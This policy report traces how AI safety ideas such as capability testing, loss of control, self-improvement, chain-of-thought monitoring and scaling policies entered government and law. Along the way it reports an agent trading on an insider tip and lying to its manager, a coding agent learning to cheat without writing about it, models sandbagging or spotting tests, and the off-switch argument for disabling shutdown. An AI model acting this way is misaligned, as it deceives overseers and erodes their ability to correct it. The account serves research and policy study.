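The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024. That August, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to AISI, the British institute, the two institutes later tested models together before release, including OpenAI's o1.

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It also renegotiated the two agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI entered new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

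### What the British institute published

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described four kinds of test. Automated question sets give a broad but shallow measure of what a model knows. Where those results look worrying, experts interact with the model to probe its abilities and try to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare what people can do with the model to what they can do with existing tools such as a search engine. Agent evaluations measure how well the model carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser.

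Its early results were mixed. On 101 questions about microbiology, the accuracy of the models it tested rose from about 5 per cent in 2021 to 60 per cent in 2023. Simple prompts immediately got past some models' safeguards. But in many cases models and web search gave people about the same information. Models could sometimes coach a novice through a problem, which search could not do, but they were wrong so often that they might also make a novice perform worse.

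The institute also showed summit delegates an experiment on what models tend to do. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal and then gave it an insider tip while the company was under financial pressure. The model traded on the tip 70 per cent of the time and often lied about it to its manager. The institute warned that one staged example was not an estimate of how often models would do this in real use.

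Most of its work measured abilities. Shevlane and colleagues had expected this kind of test to mature before the other kind, and abilities are easier to score for a government that wants to compare models.

### Which dangers governments kept, added and dropped

The British list of February 2024 overlaps heavily with the nine capabilities in the 2023 paper.

| Danger tested | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Since then |
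|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Listed | Listed | Kept in both countries |
| Weapons | Listed, for any weapon | Chemical and biological only | Kept |
| Deception and persuasion | Two separate entries | Part of "autonomous systems" | Kept, with a British research area on human influence |
| Self-replication | Listed | Part of "autonomous systems" | Kept |
| Building more capable AI | Listed | Part of "autonomous systems" | Kept |
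| Long-term planning | Listed | Part of the agent tests | No separate area |
| Situational awareness (a model knowing when someone is testing it) | Listed | Not listed | Partly covered by work on evading control |
| Political strategy | Listed | Not listed | No separate area |
| Strength of safeguards | One item among the alignment tests | A separate area | Kept |
| Bias | Not listed | Listed | Britain dropped it in February 2025 |
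| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Not listed | Not listed | Britain added them in February 2025 |

The first two rows are weak evidence of the labs' influence. Governments worried about hackers and biological weapons long before language models existed, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Self-replication and AI that builds better AI are stronger evidence because they came from alignment research. Google DeepMind had also repeated much of the list, including cyber operations and running other high-risk AI systems, in its 2023 reply to the British government.

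Bias came from a different source, a UK government discussion paper for the summit. *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) covered bias, lost jobs and a degraded information environment alongside misuse and loss of control. The institute then built a test in which a model acted as a teenager's friend and gave careers advice. The model recommended diplomacy 93 per cent of the time to a teenager with affluent parents who liked French and History. When the same teenager had less affluent parents, it recommended diplomacy 13 per cent of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead.

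A year later ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change. He was wrong about part of the programme, since the institute had published its careers test only a year before. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told reporters he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

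Ministers announced the change on the same day as an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. There is no sign that Anthropic or any other lab asked them to drop bias, and the new government, which wanted growth and national security, had its own reasons to do so.

The institute also kept persuasion on its list, while OpenAI dropped it. In October 2024 the institute's testing priorities included how far a model could manipulate people's beliefs (AISI), and human influence remains one of its research areas (AISI). The British list started close to the labs' lists, but British politics has since shaped it as much as the labs have.

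American testing has become narrower. CAISI's agreements concern national security, and the framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 is for testing how well models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

### What the method leaves out

Pre-release tests suit harms that one person could cause with one model, because testers can act out part of the harm. Job losses and a gradual loss of trust in the news depend on how millions of people use many systems, which no testing team can simulate in a few weeks. When governments rely mainly on pre-release tests, they tend to overlook these harms, even if nobody has decided that they matter less.

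Shevlane and colleagues saw part of this problem and wanted developers to keep monitoring and testing after release, because users find new applications and developers add new tools. Some researchers are also trying to make tests cover more. In December 2025, Isaac and Larter announced in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind and the institute would jointly study models that follow instructions correctly but still harm a user's wellbeing. The partners also plan to simulate real jobs to help predict AI's effects on the labour market.

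Low scores are difficult to interpret. A model that completes a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but a model may fail only because the testers haven't found the right way to ask. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it reasoned much better when prompted to work step by step. The British discussion paper listed other ways to get more out of a finished model that need few resources, such as better tools, extra training on good data, or several models working together. Users often found abilities that pre-release tests had missed.

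Chance adds to the problem. Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous task once in every 100 independent attempts. Testers who make 30 attempts will probably see nothing:

chance of no success in 30 attempts = 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

An attacker with more patience will probably succeed:

chance of at least one success in 300 attempts = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A model might also hide what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model able to recognise a test could behave well only while the test lasted. Safeguards can also hide abilities, if the model refuses a task it could do. American testers therefore ask for a different version of the model, and developers frequently give them one with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This helps testers avoid mistaking a refusal for an inability, but a model that deliberately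 underperforms could still fool them.

Developers can also spoil a test by training a model on its questions. Shevlane and colleagues compared doing this on purpose to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggested that testers keep some questions private. The British institute keeps the details of its methods confidential for this reason. As a result, outside scientists can't check whether its tests are any good.

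The institute says that its tests are not comprehensive, that it does not aim to call any system "safe", and that it is not responsible for a company's decision to release a model. Shevlane and colleagues feared that people would trust the tests too much anyway, and release risky models because the scores looked reassuring.

### A check in a real laboratory

A high score can also mislead, because a model that answers hard questions about viruses may still be little help to someone who has never worked in a lab.

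*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

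The models of the time did very well on written biology tests, so those tests had clearly overstated how much the models would help a beginner in the lab. The trial could not rule out that they helped somewhat, because only about nine people finished the core tasks, too few to tell a modest effect from none. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (slightly worse than without AI) to 2.62 (considerably better).

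The trial also tested only novices, using only models that are now well over a year old. Trained biologists might get more out of a model than novices do, and newer models are much more capable.

This leaves regulators to choose between question sets and laboratory trials. Question sets are fast and cheap enough to run on every new model, but they measure knowledge, while the danger depends on what people can do with it. A laboratory trial comes much closer to measuring that, but Hong and colleagues published theirs about half a year after it ended, when developers had already moved on to newer models. A government that waited for trials would always be regulating older models, so officials will probably keep using question sets and should treat a worrying score as a reason to investigate further.

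### Who controls the standard now

Public institutes have arguably taken over much of the lead in testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that are still unreleased. It can test in classified settings and bring in experts from across the government, which a lab can't do alone. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, the British institute gives its testing software, Inspect, to companies, academics and other governments for free, and hopes this will make testing more consistent around the world. When a lab uses Inspect, the government is influencing how the company tests its models.

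Access to unreleased models is the labs' main remaining source of control. An unreleased model exists only on its developer's computers, so the institutes need the developer's permission to test it, whereas a road safety agency can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the manufacturer. Neither institute can stop a release. Isaac and Larter describe a partnership in which Google DeepMind also shares data and ideas with the British institute. This should make the institute's scientists better at their work, but it also gives the institute more to lose in a dispute with the company. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees could ease the shortage of information, though the company would still be granting that access.

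No public evidence shows that an institute has softened a result to keep its access. But if one had, outsiders would have trouble finding out, because the agreements are voluntary and much of the testing is confidential.

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Its critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it prominence and funding. The centre has also changed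 its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The US government has begun to set the standard itself in one area, models' hacking abilities. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, calls for a classified test of these abilities. The government asks developers to hand over any model that crosses its threshold, for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive it. Officials choose the threshold, a decision that both Google DeepMind and the British government had left to companies in 2023.

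Outsiders can't tell whether officials have chosen well. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published its August testing framework in September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since they already have secure buildings and suitable staff and do not depend on developers' money. The centres would still need developers to hand over their models, which remains voluntary.

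## How "loss of control" and self-improving AI moved from alignment research into policy

Hacking tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, but governments now also worry that a model could act against the people running it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had worked on this problem for years before any lab had a safety framework.

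### What the researchers meant

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines would take control. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a speaker in a House of Lords debate this January repeated Stuart Russell's joke that humanity had responded to the warning as if sending an out-of-office reply to an alien civilisation. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good raised the possibility of self-improvement. A machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

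In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three co-authors from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford asked how to build a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. OpenAI did not exist until that December. The difficulty shows up in simple arithmetic. Suppose a system scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, always finishes if left alone, and faces a 10 per cent chance that someone switches it off midway:

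expected score if the switch works = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

expected score if the system disables the switch = 1

A system built only to maximise its score will disable its off switch, even without hostility or fear, because being switched off would lose it points. Soares and his co-authors considered compensating the system for those points. But this would make it indifferent to the switch, so it would have no reason to keep the switch working.

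*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley, offered a partial answer. A machine that is unsure what people want can treat their decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan was bad, so it has a reason not to disable the switch. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain of what they want. One co-author, Anca Dragan, later joined Google DeepMind and helped announce its 2025 research agenda.

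*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) traces the broader argument to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith. The argument is that as AI systems carry out longer plans with less supervision, many different goals would give them a reason to gather resources, which could bring them into conflict with people.

Small experiments have shown how a system can end up with a goal nobody intended. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where the coin it had to collect always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still played well but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end, because it had learned the wrong goal.

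### From Bletchley to European law

On 24 May 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Downing Street said the risks they discussed included "existential threats". By October, the UK government had made misuse and loss of control the two priorities for the Bletchley summit. Officials described loss of control as a danger from advanced AI that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions", but did not explain whose values they meant. The vocabulary came from alignment research.

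The summit's discussion was more cautious than its agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that a roundtable chaired by Singaporean minister Josephine Teo found the models of the day fairly easy to control, since they needed human prompting and generally failed at long plans. Participants were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded oversight, but they also saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. They suggested that restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable.

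In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU warned of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". European legislators later put the same 14 words into recital 110 of the EU AI Act, attributing them to "international approaches". A recital doesn't create a legal duty, but it explains the law and helps courts and officials interpret it.

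The recital also mentions models "making copies of themselves" and "training other models". The companies' July 2023 commitments to the White House mention the danger of models copying themselves. The G7 countries added the danger of models training other models in a code of conduct for AI developers that October, and the EU adopted their wording.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice defines loss of control more precisely, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Soares and his co-authors were trying to prevent something close to this ten years earlier.

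In the first full *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio distinguished active from passive loss of control. It is active when a system undermines human oversight and passive when people stop exercising that oversight, perhaps because they trust the system too much or find it too complex to follow. PauseAI, a campaign group, quotes a House of Lords Library briefing that describes the passive kind to legislators. Participants in the Bletchley roundtable had already touched on it when they said that some decisions should not be handed to AI and warned against over-reliance.

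Academics and nonprofits did most to define loss of control, and the British government played the largest part in making it an official category. The labs helped at a crucial moment, through their meeting with Sunak and through staff who co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation", which listed AI evading human control among the dangers. But Bengio and Russell, who had no product to sell, were making the same case in public, so ministers would probably have heard it without the labs.

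### What leaders mean by human control

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails:

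- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

The first puts alignment, monitoring and corrigibility into everyday language. The compact would probably be a political promise like earlier summit declarations, and Burnham has not said what would happen to a country that broke it. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, which may show how testable the guardrails are.

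Burnham relied on a letter from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They also wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

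The directors were describing a technical failure, but Burnham also addressed who should have authority over AI, saying that its future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". In September he had already argued that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

American officials have applied the idea mainly to war, drawing more on arms control than on alignment research. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge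 of military AI*, 2026). The agreement extends an understanding of November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Xi's version is broader. In September he told Trump that AI should stay "always under human control" and that their countries could jointly prevent its misuse, according to China's account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. An expert committee advising the Chinese government had already included keeping AI under human control at all times in its 2021 ethical norms, two years before the Bletchley summit. Trump, by contrast, warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

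The September visit's more practical results were a regular AI dialogue and a channel through which the two governments can tell each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Xinhua's list still calls it AI. Bostrom had used "superintelligence" for a mind far beyond the best human ones, whereas Bessent uses it for the technology in general.

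All these people can endorse human control because they mean different things by it. A commander who approves every strike on a model's advice, without being able to check it, follows Bessent's rule even if the model is pursuing its own goal. A lab whose models obey it perfectly would have solved Soares's problem, but a private company would still be making the decisions that Burnham wants elected governments to make. Xi's phrase doesn't specify which humans have control, and a government could use it to justify supervising citizens as well as machines.

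### AI that speeds up AI research

Companies played a larger part in bringing I. J. Good's idea of a self-improving machine into policy. Bostrom and others had continued to discuss the idea, but the AI labs turned it into something a company could test for.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, listed AI research as one of its four risk areas. That October, Anthropic set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or dramatically speed up AI progress. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach "Critical" is for AI to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

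In his November speech, Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI systems approached the ability to build themselves without human control. The institute had told him by letter that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reports. Two of the letter's figures came from the labs. OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

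A simple model helps to interpret the second figure. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace and nothing can happen in parallel. The limit is then:

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

If 26 per cent of research work were automated, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Automating 90 per cent could make it ten times as fast, and 99 per cent a hundred times. These figures ignore other limits, such as the computing power that experiments need, but they show why the last stretch of automation matters most and why a law triggered only by a large speed-up might leave little time to respond.

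US legislators have begun to use both ideas. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" partly as a system subverting oversight or shutdown, and its definition of superintelligence includes a system's capacity to modify or enhance itself. The SAFE AI discussion draft addresses the same concern with limits on capability growth.

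Labs did the most to bring this term into policy. They wrote the thresholds and have most of the evidence, because the research happens on their own computers. Two days before his speech, Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and, according to the Prime Minister's Office, asked what they were seeing in their research. The government is coming to depend on the companies it regulates for information, which is known as information capture. This is not obviously harmful here, since what the companies reported gave ministers a reason to restrict them. The government could reduce this dependence by asking for the underlying records as well as the totals.

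### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read it for signs of cheating or plans to cause harm. Tamera Lanham proposed this kind of oversight in 2022 on an online forum for alignment researchers.

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed both the value and the weakness of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Their coding agent sometimes wrote that it was going to cheat on a test, and a monitor that read such remarks caught far more cheating than one that saw only the agent's actions. When the team penalised the agent for these remarks, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

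*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from July 2025, gave the idea joint backing from researchers in government and industry. Of its 41 authors, the first, Tomek Korbak, worked at the British institute, the second at Apollo Research, and the last three at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The paper asked developers to measure how well outsiders could monitor each model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. It called the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile because new training methods, or models that reason without words, could remove it.

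In December 2026 the British institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also found that other methods couldn't yet fully replace monitoring that reasoning.

A model's chain of thought may also mislead a reviewer. Faisal reports that when the institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review transcripts, the model missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them, and in 51 per cent when it could also see the chain of thought. If that summary is accurate, a plausible explanation written by one model can cause another to miss a problem. Astra also suspected in 85 per cent of runs that someone was testing it.

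The idea that a model's reasoning should stay readable has barely entered law. The EU's Code of Practice mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one example of an emerging safeguard but does not require it. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around monitoring, but neither it nor the EU AI Act requires them to keep a model's reasoning readable. A firm rule would be hard to write while researchers are still working out how to measure readability, and it might force companies to give up more efficient designs.

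Lab researchers, nonprofits and a government institute all helped spread this term, so no group can claim most of the credit. But the labs have the most power over what happens next, because a change in training can make a model's reasoning unreadable before any legislature acts.

### Whether the terms crowd out present harms

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers describe AI safety broadly but in practice often treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. The "safety" label affects who gets funding and whom officials treat as an expert. They propose that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as safety research and be judged on its merits. They don't dismiss the larger dangers, and Kirk-Giannini has written about the risks of advanced AI.

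Britain's summit fits their description well. The UK government defined AI safety as preventing many kinds of harm, including psychological and economic harm, but the two priorities it gave the summit left most of them out. A separate roundtable did discuss society, and its chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, used the other camp's language when she called AI's effects on democracy, civil rights and equality an "existential threat" in a summary. In this January's Lords debate, a speaker again asked for a definition of safety that included financial, societal and mental health risks.

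Defenders of the newer terms answer that the public fears these dangers too, and that worrying about one harm doesn't stop people from worrying about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the second point in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Reading about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. But participants worried more about present harms throughout, which gives some support to the critics' view of what officials should put first.

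The experiments also tested readers, who can worry about several things at once. A summit lasts two days and a testing institute has limited staff, so choosing some topics means leaving out others. Burnham's guardrails leave the same gap as the Bletchley agenda. A hiring program that turned away older applicants would fully meet the first guardrail if the employer wanted that result and could inspect the program and switch it off at any time.

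## How company scaling policies became legal duties

A safety framework commits a company to particular steps, whereas a term such as "loss of control" only names a danger. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023 as a voluntary policy. California has required large frontier developers to publish one since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. The EU expects one from developers that sign its Code of Practice and make the most capable models.

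### What a safety framework contains

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic wrote that its commitments followed the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, were developing, and thanked the group for "substantial advice and collaboration". It also credited policy proposals then emerging in Britain, the EU and the United States, so governments had some influence on the policy before any of them borrowed from it.

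Anthropic's policy dealt with two sources of catastrophe. People might misuse a model, for example to build a biological weapon, or a model might act on its own in ways its designers did not intend. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program belongs at level 1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. The model sometimes gave information about weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be much use.

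A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of the tasks Anthropic listed as early signs of self-replication.

To detect when a model was approaching level 3, Anthropic planned to run tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Passing had to mean that level 3 was still at least a sixfold increase away. If a model passed at 1 unit of effective compute, the next tests would come at 4 units, and models should not reach level 3 before 6 units. In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to test more often, after every doubling of effective compute.

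Level 3 required security strong enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model's weights and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could release the model only if experts had tried to misuse it and found no risk of catastrophe. If these safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling", delay new releases, or both.

### What Anthropic promises now

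Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). If a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, the company promises to keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development, run ambitious security projects and publish its findings. It also recommends that all developers of such models make a strong argument that the model will not cause or enable a catastrophe, but it does not commit to doing this alone.

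In version 3.4 of its scaling policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its main competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk but Anthropic's own protections are weaker. It may also pause in other circumstances, but does not promise to.

Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic considered some safeguards against theft by states impossible without government help.

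Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise to pause already had an exception, in a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also note that the company kept all its existing protections and added regular risk reports, in which it assesses the overall danger. The new version mainly weakened what Anthropic had promised about future models.

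### From "responsible scaling" to "comply with"

Five weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect, the British government recommended "responsible capability scaling". Adding the word "capability" made it clearer that the danger came from what a model could do, regardless of its size. The change was small, because Anthropic had already defined "scaling" to include better algorithms as well as more computation. The government said in its press notice that a company would decide in advance when to "slow or, in fact, pause" its work.

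This was close to Anthropic's commitment to pause, though the British paper only made a suggestion. In its reply to the government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "heartened" and presented its own policy as an example of what ministers wanted.

Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments before the Seoul summit in May 2024. The commitments dropped the word "scaling", and the companies promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks". Each would set thresholds at which a risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The pledge extended one company's promise to most of the industry, but it carried no penalty and let each signatory decide what was intolerable.

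California's SB 53 (2025) added a penalty for noncompliance. Under the law, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

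The legislature left out the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. A company must describe how it decides before release whether its safeguards are adequate, but the law does not forbid the release if they are inadequate. The company must also describe how it uses outside assessors, but it does not have to use any.

New York's legislature first required a "safety and security protocol" and banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Legislators removed the ban when they replaced that text with one close to California's. The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is stricter on this point. A company that signs may continue developing or selling a model only if the remaining risks are "determined to be acceptable". The company decides this itself but must justify its decision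 to the European Commission.

The evidence that legislators took the framework from the labs is unusually good, because California's legislators said so in the statute. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily. They add that some companies' reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public, so reporting had to be mandatory. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that it and other labs already followed. In 2026 the company claimed only that the principles behind such policies had "helped to inform" the laws. Williams and Freund go further and call the frameworks a foundation for the laws.

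### Who sets the threshold

None of these texts specifies how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards become compulsory. That decision stays with the company.

| Instrument | Who sets the capability thresholds | What the text itself fixes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company, with input from governments "as appropriate" | The steps a company should follow | None |
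| California SB 53 (2025) | Each large developer | How much harm counts as catastrophic | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Each large developer | How much harm counts, and a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of it | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat offences |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Each large developer | How much harm counts as catastrophic | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat offences |
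| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Each company, which must justify its choice to the Commission | Four types of risk that every signatory must assess | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code is voluntary. The fines come from the AI Act, which requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Signing the Code is one way to show compliance, and a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

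For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million under California's SB 53 and $600 million under European law. A company that broke the California law in several ways could face several fines. Only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53.

A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one lab writes that it will add safeguards before releasing any model that solves more than 60 per cent of a set of virology problems, and another writes that it will weigh all the evidence. If both release a model that scores 70 per cent without adding safeguards, the attorney general has a clear case against the first lab and hardly any against the second. SB 53 limits this problem a little by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and by requiring large developers to publish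 summaries of their assessments. Outsiders can then see that the second lab's framework is vague, even if nobody can fine the company for that.

The case for letting companies set thresholds is that the science changes quickly. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that early signs of self-replication would lead only to further tests, and no longer to level 3 safeguards. It also dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic (2026) explained that its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. A legislature that had copied either rule into a statute in early 2024 would have needed another statute to remove it. But both changes loosened Anthropic's rules, and no one outside the company had to agree with its reasons.

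A legislature could set the standard itself without fixing technical details. New York's original ban did this by using the word "unreasonable", which courts already interpret in many areas of law. Companies would have had less certainty about what they could release, but a weak framework would not have protected them.

### Where the definition of catastrophe came from

California's legislators did set their own figures for the amount of harm. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

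- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The three categories resemble the labs' own lists, which also combined weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour, but the figures differ. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, close to the scale that Shevlane and colleagues had used four months earlier. California's financial threshold is at least 200 times lower than Anthropic's.

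The figures developed through a series of state bills. SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill, covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage, according to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. A July 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the threshold as more than 100 people or $1 billion. The first version of New York's bill used nearly the same figures. By September, SB 53's threshold had dropped to 50 people. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists many changes, most of which narrowed the bill, but omits the reduction from 100 to 50, which widened it.

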